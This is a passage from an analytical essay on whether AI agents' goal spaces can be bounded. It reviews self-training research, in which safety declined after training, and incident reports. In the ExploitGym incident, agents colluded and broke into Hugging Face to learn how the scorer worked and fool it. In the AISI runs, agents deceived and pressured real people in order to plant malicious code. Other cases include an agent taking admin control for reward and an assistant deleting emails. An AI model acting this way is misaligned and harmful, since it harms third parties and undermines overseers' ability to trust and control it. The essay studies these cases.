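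When nobody suggested a task, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator and a temperature converter. It also wrote programs to recognise leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several to recognise perfect and square numbers. Many of these are typical exercises in beginners' programming courses, and Nachkov and colleagues observe that such tasks are common in language models' training data.

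The agent solved its tasks very well but was much worse at choosing them. It sometimes forgot to record that it had finished a task, then set itself the same one in the next run. It explored its folder only if the system prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it chose them in the next run but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared. It also failed at questions about itself. It could explain how "the agent" in the folder worked, but it didn't connect that program with the one it was running on.

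Nachkov and colleagues want agents that are "bounded at the implementation level" but whose behaviour appears unbounded. The unbounded behaviour seems more like an ambition than a finding, because this agent returned to square numbers so often.

The agent could attempt almost anything that needs only Python and some files, so it was a habit from training that kept it to calculators. Such a habit can make an agent predictable, but it isn't a bounded goal space, because nothing stops the agent from departing from it. One sentence in the prompt changed what this agent did. Nachkov and colleagues also propose training future agents to explore and choose tasks better, which would presumably weaken the habit further. Their account is qualitative and covers one small model, so it doesn't estimate how often a stronger agent would choose something unexpected.

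### Puzzles that a model makes for itself

Designers can keep a much tighter hold on the tasks while still letting a model invent them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained models on programming puzzles that the models made up themselves. Every puzzle involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, the input 3 gives the output 7. The puzzles come in three types:

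- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it.
- Induction: given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The computer can check each answer by running code. In an abduction puzzle, it accepts any input that produces the right output, even if the puzzle was created with a different input.

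One model both invents the puzzles and solves them. When it invents a deduction or abduction puzzle, its prompt includes a few of its earlier ones and an instruction to produce something different. Software then checks that the puzzle's program runs, gives the same output twice and uses no modules (ready-made packages of code) from a forbidden list. If the puzzle passes, the model attempts it several times. The reward for inventing it is 1 − r, where r is the model's success rate, except that a puzzle the model always or never solves earns nothing. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and one solved seven times earns 0.125, so the model learns to invent puzzles that it can only just solve.

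Zhao and colleagues describe this as open-ended learning, but they bounded the goal space by fixing the three puzzle types and the checks in advance. The space still contains far too many goals for anyone to read through. The tests of whether a goal has been achieved are much more reliable than those available to a tidying robot, because running a program establishes its output, while a classifier can only estimate whether the toys are away.

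Zhao and colleagues restricted the puzzles' form more firmly than what the programs inside them could do. Their published list of 15 forbidden modules omits Python's standard module for network connections. They instruct the model in the prompt to avoid network requests, but an instruction is weaker than a check. They recommend running the code on a separate service for greater safety.

The training raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on problems collected by people. The coding model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it had practised only on code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another developer, gained only 3.2 points. All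 these models had already learned from a great deal of human writing, so the "zero" in the paper's title refers only to the later stage of training.

Learning to invent better puzzles contributed surprisingly little compared with practice at solving them. In one comparison, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.0 points from the full method. It gained 5.6 when Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve puzzles and prompted it to invent them without training it to do so.

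While planning a new puzzle at step 132 of training, a Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several worrying passages of reasoning from the same model.

It is hard to know how much to read into this. The prompt was for a challenging puzzle to serve as an IQ test, and the reward is highest when the solver nearly always fails. The aim of outsmarting the solver is therefore close to what the designers asked for, although the remark about less intelligent humans is not. The training system would accept only a Python puzzle of a permitted type, whatever the model wrote while planning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to manage such a self-improving system safely, and conclude that it still needs oversight.

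### What self-training does to safety

Fixing the type of task limits which tasks a model can set itself, but not what it learns from them. The improvement in mathematics is a welcome example, because none of the three puzzle types was a mathematics exam. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested for unwelcome changes by giving harmful requests from standard safety benchmarks to models before and after Absolute Zero training. In every case, the model was less safe after training.

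They also repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, tested safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. Safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One of the trained models responded safely to 59.5% of test requests. A short course of safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below the model's starting level.

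The Absolute Zero models are an imperfect test of whether safety declines, because they started as base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. They therefore had less safety to lose than a finished product. But Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in AgentGen, which started from a version of Llama that had already had this training. AgentGen generates simulated environments, invents planning tasks within them and trains on the results.

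A third system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by setting itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. In the examples that Shao and colleagues describe, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites afterwards. It also became less safe in most of the risk categories they tested.

These experiments don't show that the models became less safe because they chose their own tasks. Earlier research, which Shao and colleagues cite, found that further training can weaken a model's safety even when the people training it don't intend that. To isolate the effect of choosing tasks, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on its own puzzles and another on the same number of human-written puzzles of the same types. If both became equally unsafe, further restricting the choice of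 puzzles would not help, but testing the model's safety again after training would, whoever wrote the puzzles.

Other experiments by Shao and colleagues make this explanation more plausible, because safety also fell in agents that learned from assigned tasks. In some of these agents, the underlying model didn't change. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. When given those strategies, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code. Refusals also fell in another experiment, in which an automatic search rearranged the steps an agent followed to write programs and kept the arrangements that scored best on coding problems.

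| What the agent accumulated or changed | Measure | Before | After | After a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from past coding problems | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The order of steps for writing code | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Records of past customers and patients | Unsafe decisions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

After gathering its strategies, the coding agent refused 45 percentage points fewer requests, but the share for which it produced working malicious code rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm. The 71.8% figure for unsafe decisions in the last row is an average over several models on 40 test cases. Shao and colleagues wrote the past records in those cases themselves, so the figure is not an estimate of how often such mistakes would happen in ordinary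 use.

In the new arrangement, the agent wrote three solutions to each problem and combined them or picked the best, which is a sensible way to write better programs. But when one attempt refuses a malicious request and another complies in detail, the detailed one looks better. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time independently, all three would refuse only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% refusal rate that Shao and colleagues measured. Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Nobody had given the agent a new goal, and an inspector would probably have approved the arrangement.

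An agent can also acquire something like a new goal while working on an assigned one. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its customer ratings over 100 rounds. Its decisions stayed about equally safe until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds, and its safety score collapsed. Giving refunds had started as one way to satisfy customers, but the agent now pursued it even when refunds no longer served the business. A check of the agent's assigned goal would have found nothing wrong, and a safety test at round 50 would have come slightly too early to detect the problem.

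### Who decides that a goal is out of range

Judging whether an agent's goals went beyond what its designers expected requires knowing what they expected. The experiments differ a good deal in how much is known about those expectations.

| Experiment | Goals available to the agent | Did they leave the expected range? | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | Anything it could pursue by writing, saving notes and messaging | No range set beforehand | The researcher, from the transcripts |
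| Nachkov and colleagues | Almost anything it could do with code and files | Apparently not; mostly familiar exercises | The researchers, informally |
| Ye and colleagues | Ways of exploring a simulated world | Unknown; the score counts only listed discoveries | A checklist written in advance |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three types of programming puzzle | Not in type, though some reasoning was alarming | Software for the puzzles, researchers for the reasoning |
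| Shao and colleagues | Varied; some systems invented tasks and others received them | They measured conduct instead, and it became less safe | Mostly automated judges, with some human checks |

Only the Absolute Zero puzzles had a range defined precisely enough for software to enforce. That precision also limited the check to the puzzles, so it could not detect the Llama model's remark about humans, which the researchers noticed by reading the model's output, or the loss of safety, which a different team found with different tests.

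Nobody recorded predictions of what the agents would do before the two experiments that gave them the most freedom. Calculators and essays on the Ship of Theseus seem unsurprising, but that is a judgement made in hindsight. In a stricter experiment, people would list the goals they expect before the agent starts, and raters who didn't know which model was running could then compare its choices with the list. The agent would also need tools that could do some harm, at least in simulation, because an agent that can only write notes has few opportunities to do anything unexpectedly harmful.

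Using models as raters would make the work cheaper, but their ratings may not agree. Szeider had each of six models take over every finished run and then rate its own conscious experience, from 1 for none to 10 for something comparable to a human's. On GPT-5's runs, GPT-5 gave itself an average rating of 1.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave itself 7.3. Across all the runs, the correlation between raters was only 0.23. Consciousness is unusually hard to rate, and models may agree much better about whether a goal is harmful or unexpected. Designers who plan to rely on a model's ratings should measure that agreement first, using goals that people have already judged.

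## Incidents with deployed and tested agents

Most of the agents in these experiments had few tools that could do harm. In 2026, agents with internet access and considerable hacking skill caused trouble outside the laboratory, and the records of these incidents provide a different kind of evidence about restricting goals.

How much a restriction on self-set goals would have helped depends on which limit the agent exceeded. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a cheap flight. The assistant might break into the airline's computer to get a discount, which is an unapproved means to an assigned goal. It might lose track of an instruction to ask before paying, or edit the file that contains the instruction. Or it might forget about the flight and start mapping every airport in Europe. The assistant sets itself a new goal only in the last case, so restricting the goals it can set itself would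 directly prevent only that case.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a practice program and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached internal systems and some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

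OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

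Both reports attribute the problems to exercises that nobody could complete as instructed. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the practice programs. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. Hundreds of agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, largely to look for clues about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

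Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were cheating by looking for the answers. On either account, the agents wanted a passing score. The count is better evidence than OpenAI's summary, though the investigators had no time to check the sorting closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

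The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and another noted that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Fortune (2026) had suggested otherwise in July, reporting that the models might not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under what it considered false pretences, but none of them alerted a human.

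### Whether the agents had acquired a new goal

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That is true if the goal was what OpenAI wanted, a working attack through the specified weakness. The agents instead tried to get a pass from the scorer. They followed the achievement test, or their mistaken idea of it, when it did not match the goal it was supposed to measure.

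This is a change of aim, but it's hard to call it goal invention. OpenAI had given each agent a single task and told it which method to use. Permitting fewer goals wouldn't have helped, because each agent was already limited to one.

The agents' willingness to help each other is a better candidate for a new goal. Nobody had told them to help, and at least one agent noted this in its reasoning. Yet some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would be useful to the others. One of these agents still had a very large budget left when the others pressed it to volunteer. It agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

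One of the investigators wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. That would explain most of what happened, including why 66 of the 100 agents were interested in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure, much as the theory of instrumental subgoals predicts. It doesn't explain the volunteers, because wrecking its own task doesn't help an agent complete it.

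The volunteers' behavior has less dramatic explanations than an agent choosing a cause. Many thought their own attempts were already lost, so they had little to give up. They may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to improvised channels. Some of the volunteers still cared about their assigned task. Minutes before submitting its work, one agent removed an experiment it had proposed itself, because it judged the risk to its own result too high. Of the 100 agents, 21 mentioned helping others as a reason to join the attack. The evidence suggests that training gave the agents a cooperative habit that sometimes outweighed the assigned goal. It is debatable whether this habit counts as a new end, but it is the closest thing to one in these records.

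Training had also rewarded the agents for exceeding their bounds. In one exercise that OpenAI describes, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent during part of a training run that contributed to the research model. Training explicitly rewarded agents for completing the exercise, which favoured those that used whatever means worked.

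### AISI's 122 test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident two weeks later. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on hacking challenges in simulated networks. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

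Here too, people had assigned the agent's goal. AISI concludes that the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The term is apt because a genie grants the wish, but in a way the wisher would not have agreed to.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. It had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

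It is also unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real, and AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, does not settle the question. Better information about where the simulation ends would help an agent that mistook a real person for part of it, but would not fix the more serious fault of an agent that knew the person was real and went ahead.

The counts suggest that the model matters. Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, which happened in a single run. That gives these rates:

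| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such behaviour, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time, but that calculation wrongly assumes the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent.

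Both incidents suggest that people who assign goals to an agent should check whether it can achieve them, as well as whether they are acceptable. Bounded goal spaces can contain many impossible goals, as Gaven and colleagues' Little-Zoo did, but an agent that chooses goals by learning progress will mostly avoid them. The ExploitGym agents, by contrast, had one assigned task each, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. Some freedom over their goals, even just the freedom to give one up, might have made these agents safer.

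### Deleted emails and edited settings

Reports about agents in ordinary use are much weaker evidence. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people can run on their own computers and connect to their email and files. Sheth and colleagues cite trade-press reports of an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails and of an agent that changed a configuration file. An investigator needs an agent's instructions and a log of its actions to establish what it was pursuing, and even a careful journalist may have neither. Fortune's early account of the Hugging Face breach had to rely on what the companies had released by then, and the transcripts later contradicted it on whether the agents knew what they were doing.

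If the reports are accurate, the agent seems to have deleted the emails because it lost an instruction. An agent built on a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software often summarises older messages to make room. The summary can omit an instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything" but keep the task of clearing the inbox. The agent then pursues the goal without the condition that made it acceptable. A fixed rule outside the conversation would be more reliable. For example, the email program could require the user to confirm every deletion.

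The changed configuration file may be more worrying. Such files can hold the standing instructions that an agent reads whenever it starts, including any limits on its goals. An agent that can rewrite the file can remove those limits, deliberately or by accident. But people often ask agents to change settings, and a wrong change may just be a mistake. The report would need to show what the agent changed and why to count as evidence that the agent had altered its own goals. In either case, the owner can deny the agent permission to edit the file, which restricts its affordances without changing its goals.

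Sheth and colleagues also cite a study of drift on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. Agents that read each other's posts could quite plausibly drift, since Menon and colleagues found that some models drifted after inheriting another model's history. But posts are poor evidence of goals. An agent can write about wanting independence and do nothing about it, and its owner may have told it what to write. A researcher would need the owners' prompts, and preferably a record of what the agents did elsewhere, to tell whether any agent's goals had changed.

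### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In early September, OpenAI said in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. One reason was that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

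The decision shows that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to hold back a product, but it doesn't show what the problem was. "Scope" can refer to the systems an agent may access, the methods it may use or the jobs it may take on. A model that uses a forbidden password to finish its assigned work and a model that starts work nobody requested would both fail a test of staying within scope, but only the second would be setting its own goals. Improvement in one model evidently doesn't guarantee that its successor will do as well, so developers have to repeat these tests for each version.

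### How many cases involve an invented goal

| Case | Assigned goal | What the agents pursued | What they exceeded | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack a practice program through a specified weakness | A passing score, and sometimes other agents' success | Permitted means, and arguably the goal itself where agents gave up their own attempts | Strong: transcripts, messages and two investigations |
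| AISI's test runs | Solve a simulated hacking challenge | A solution, partly by trying to deceive real people | Permitted means | Strong: AISI reviewed every run |
| OpenClaw, deleted emails | Probably a chore involving email | Probably the same chore | Probably a lost constraint | Weak: trade press |
| OpenClaw, configuration file | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly standing instructions | Weak: trade press |
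| MoltBook | Varied with the owner | Unclear | Unclear | Weak for goals: posts show what agents write |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test tasks | Not public | Authorised scope | Weak for goals: no published details |

None of the six incidents is a clear case of an agent inventing a final goal and causing harm in pursuit of it. In the two with good evidence, agents pursued an assigned task, or a passing score on it, by means that nobody had approved. OpenAI and AISI are addressing this by tightening network access and adding monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens. AISI is also checking that its tasks can be solved within the rules. None of these measures limits which goals an agent can have.

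Invented goals could be far more dangerous than assigned ones, even though none of these four cases involved an invented goal. Nearly all the agents in these cases had an assigned goal, so most of their failures were bound to occur in pursuing assigned goals. Suppose that 1% of agents in use invent their own goals, and that each of them is ten times as likely as any other agent to cause an incident. They would still account for only about 9% of incidents, and a sample of four incidents would include none of theirs 68% of the time.

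### What incident reports leave out

To find out how risky a kind of agent is, researchers need to know how many such agents ran without incident. Only AISI published this figure, reporting that 112 of 122 runs were uneventful. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but the exact number is withheld. If there were 20,000 or more, at most 3.5% of them took part in the attack, which suggests a rare lapse. Yet over 90% of the agents that were already active on the message board joined in, which suggests that nearly all agents would be willing to. Agents that never found the board may have been better behaved, or they may just not have had the opportunity.

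The investigators couldn't settle this from the transcripts, because they received only those of agents that appeared to have taken part in the intrusion or used the board. They would have needed a comparison group, such as agents with equally impossible tasks that never discovered the others. They also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

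OpenAI's own comparisons found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. In a new test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise forbidden systems could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the software and system prompt that customers get. This large reduction came from instructions and surrounding software rather than from any change to the assigned goal. But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so it's unclear which of them helped. The relative figure also doesn't show how many agents would still misbehave. If half of the agents had misbehaved before, a fall to 1% of that level would still leave 100 out of 20,000. Even a few could matter, since in July a single agent's message was enough to start the board that drew in over a thousand others.

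Reports also depend on someone noticing the incident. In late June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. AISI caught its incident through general security monitoring and is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Both organisations noticed because the agents moved data or attacked computers. An agent that took up a goal of its own and did no visible damage would probably have gone unnoticed, so incident reports can't show how often that happens or how often it ends well.

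A report on one incident rarely shows what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. Researchers could study these questions more directly by giving copies of one model the same challenges on a sealed network, making half of the challenges impossible, and allowing half of the copies to drop a challenge and choose another. If they counted every run, they would learn how much of the misconduct comes from impossible tasks and whether letting an agent change its goal makes it better or worse.

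## Whether capable agents need unbounded goal spaces

Restricting an agent's goals protects people only for as long as developers keep the restriction, and they will be tempted to drop it if it makes their agents less capable. The argument that competition will force them to drop it has three premises:

1. The most capable AI systems will have to make discoveries that nobody specified in advance.
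2. Making such discoveries requires goals that nobody specified in advance.
3. Developers who restrict their agents' goals will lose to developers who don't.

If all three premises are true, a bounded goal space is at best a temporary safeguard. The premises come from different writers, most of whom were addressing other questions.

Hughes and colleagues define superhuman AI as AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They doubt that training on ever larger collections of human data will produce it. They argue that such a system would have to form its own explanations, test them against evidence and work out what to learn from next. This is hard to dispute, because anyone who could fully specify a discovery in advance would already have made it.

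The second premise has more varied support. In *Position Paper*, Minai (2025) lists thirteen attributes that a useful general agent needs, including creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue goals it generates itself. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all thirteen, because otherwise it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. Since the same attributes would let the robot deceive and disobey, he recommends settling for "bounded alignment". This means behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time, which is roughly what people expect from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

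In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik uses the example of children to argue that setting goals and creating new ones is a big part of intelligence. Each human generation grows up in a slightly different world and has to invent goals and values to suit it. Gopnik argues that a truly intelligent machine should likewise recognise when the world has changed and its goals should change too, so more intelligence may inevitably bring more autonomy.

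In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen gives commercial reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. A system that chooses its own actions is faster than a tool that only gives advice, because the tool has to wait for a person to act. The agent can also learn better by choosing which data to study and which calculations to run. This argument supports the third premise only in part, because an agent can make all those choices in pursuit of a goal that somebody assigned.

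### Searching for novelty in a maze

The best-known experimental support for the second premise comes from Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They bred simulated robots, each steered by a small neural network, to find their way through mazes. The program kept a population of 250 robots, made new ones by varying the networks of high scorers, and continued for up to 250,000 attempts. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

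In one version, a robot's score was 300 minus its final distance from the goal. In the other, called novelty search, the score was the average distance from the robot's finishing point to the 15 nearest finishing points of other robots, either in the current population or in an archive of earlier ones. The goal's location did not affect this score. A robot that stopped in a crowded corner, on average 2 units from its nearest neighbours, would score 2, while one that stopped in an empty corridor, on average 40 units from its nearest neighbours, would score 40, even if the corridor led away from the goal.

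The mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. Suppose a robot in a dead end finishes 20 units from the goal, while one that has learned the first part of the correct route finishes 120 units away. The distance score gives them 280 and 180, so the program breeds from the stuck robot. Researchers call such a score deceptive. Novelty search soon stops rewarding robots for reaching the dead end because so many have already stopped there.

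| How the program chose robots to breed from | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| At random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Novelty search also solved the medium maze about three times as fast as scoring robots by their distance from the goal, taking 18,274 attempts on average instead of 56,334. In the hard maze, distance scoring worked no better than choosing robots at random.

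*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports a rerun with the same ranking but weaker results. Selection by distance solved the medium maze 50 times and never solved either of two harder ones. Novelty search also solved the medium maze 50 times, and it solved the harder two 23 and 14 times. Novelty search's advantage is therefore real, but the earlier result of 39 successes in 40 runs was unusually good.

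In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley conclude that, in general, the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide a search. Straight-line distance is a bad score for a maze, and distance along the corridors would have worked. But calculating that distance requires a map of the maze, and nobody has a map of the route to a major discovery.

Lehman and Stanley hoped novelty search would work far beyond mazes. For instance, every beginner loses to a world-class draughts player, so a score based on winning gives no guidance. Novelty search could instead look for new ways to lose until it found a way to win.

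But there are an enormous number of ways to lose at draughts, and later work found that novelty search can explore a space that large without finding good solutions. Cuccu and Gomez tried a task with many more possible solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for performance. Adding novelty to an ordinary objective did help, because it kept the population varied. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) also combines novelty with an objective, because novelty search can perform poorly if the space of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task.

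Novelty search's success depended heavily on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for selection by distance. A robot could finish somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside, without learning to navigate corridors. Lehman and Stanley later proposed giving no credit for novelty to robots that fail to meet a minimum standard.

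Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, looked for a more general explanation. They note that adding detail to the description of a robot's behaviour did no significant harm in one maze, so the size of the space can't be the whole problem. They argue that performance depends on whether the description treats robots as alike when their descendants have similar prospects. If it recorded how often a robot spun on the spot, for example, two robots with equally poor prospects would count as different, and the search would waste time on both. Their experiments largely supported this view.

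Novelty search does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest handing promising results to a search with an objective.

The novelty search experiment only weakly supports unbounded goal spaces because it depended on a bounded goal space. The experimenters described behaviour by where a robot finished, walls limited where it could finish, and the experimenters decided which finishing point counted as success. Novelty search explored this fixed set of finishing points without favouring any of them, and it failed when the walls were removed and the set was opened up. The experiment does show that an agent with a fixed goal may need considerable freedom in how it searches for a way to reach that goal.

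### Open search and open ends

The second premise is false as it stands, because it mixes up searching freely for means with choosing ends freely. FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to evolve computer programs, searches freely only for means. Sheth and colleagues describe how, after about a million iterations, it found a useful new rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. People chose the problem and the way to score answers, but nobody specified the rule.

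A defender of unbounded goal spaces could reply that bin packing has a clear measure of success, which much of science lacks. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo. They argue that the rules of Go keep its search manageable, and that self-play could never lead it to a discovery that combines several sciences. Some advances also begin with a question nobody had thought to ask.

Even so, a person can assign a broad goal, such as finding a cheaper material for batteries, and let the system come up with the questions. Minai accepts that a user may specify an agent's ultimate goal and leave the subgoals and means to the agent. His waiter can decide to mop up a spill because somebody told it to look after the diners. A machine that did any job people gave it, and nothing else, would be extremely valuable whether or not it met Minai's definition of general intelligence. He defines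 it as an agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf", which requires the agent to have ends of its own.

This answer to the competitiveness argument is less reassuring about safety, because it keeps an agent capable by letting it choose its own means and subgoals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage by using unapproved means to pursue an assigned task.

Better evidence for the second premise comes from systems that invent their own training tasks. POET, which Hughes and colleagues describe, generates obstacle courses while training agents to cross them, and sometimes moves an agent from one course to another. Some agents eventually crossed courses that they could not have learned to cross through direct training. They learned the necessary skills on other courses, which no one would have thought to assign as preparation.

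POET still has a bounded goal space, because its designers fixed the features it can use to build a course. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop progressing once its agents can cross every course those features allow. The novelty of AdA, the agent in a simulated 3D world, levelled off for a similar reason. So a bounded space can support a lot of unplanned learning but may eventually hold an agent back. Designers can then enlarge the space, and the competitive disadvantage of the restriction depends largely on how often they have to do this and how long each review takes.

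The changing world Gopnik describes raises the same issue. If a family buys a dishwasher, a tidying robot whose goals are limited to thirty placements can't load it until somebody adds new goals. That is a minor nuisance for a household, but a trading firm whose markets change every hour could not wait for a committee to approve each new goal, though it could approve a broad rule in advance.

### What assigned goals had achieved by 2026

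AI systems have progressed rapidly on assigned mathematics problems. If assigned goals were already holding them back, that progress should have begun to stall. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems and then solved the last problem that every AI system had failed.

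Benchmark problems have answers that somebody already knows, so solving them isn't discovery. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 is closer to discovery. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. OpenAI warns that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. If the proof holds up, the model will have discovered something nobody could have specified while pursuing a goal that mathematicians set in the last century.

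OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it adds that "people still set our research priorities". People also had to intervene in over half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

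Agents left to choose their own goals have produced nothing comparable. Szeider's agents mostly wrote about themselves, and the one that Nachkov and colleagues built wrote calculators. This comparison is unfair to open goal invention, because those agents were weaker and had little time, while developers have spent vast sums on training models to complete assigned tasks. The results of 2026 show that a system can achieve a great deal with assigned goals, but not how much more a system that chose its own goals would have achieved, since nobody has seriously tried to build one at that scale.

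### Doing without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose removing an AI system's goals instead of restricting them. Their Scientist AI would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A chemist could ask how likely a compound is to be toxic, then ask for the reasons behind each step of the estimate.

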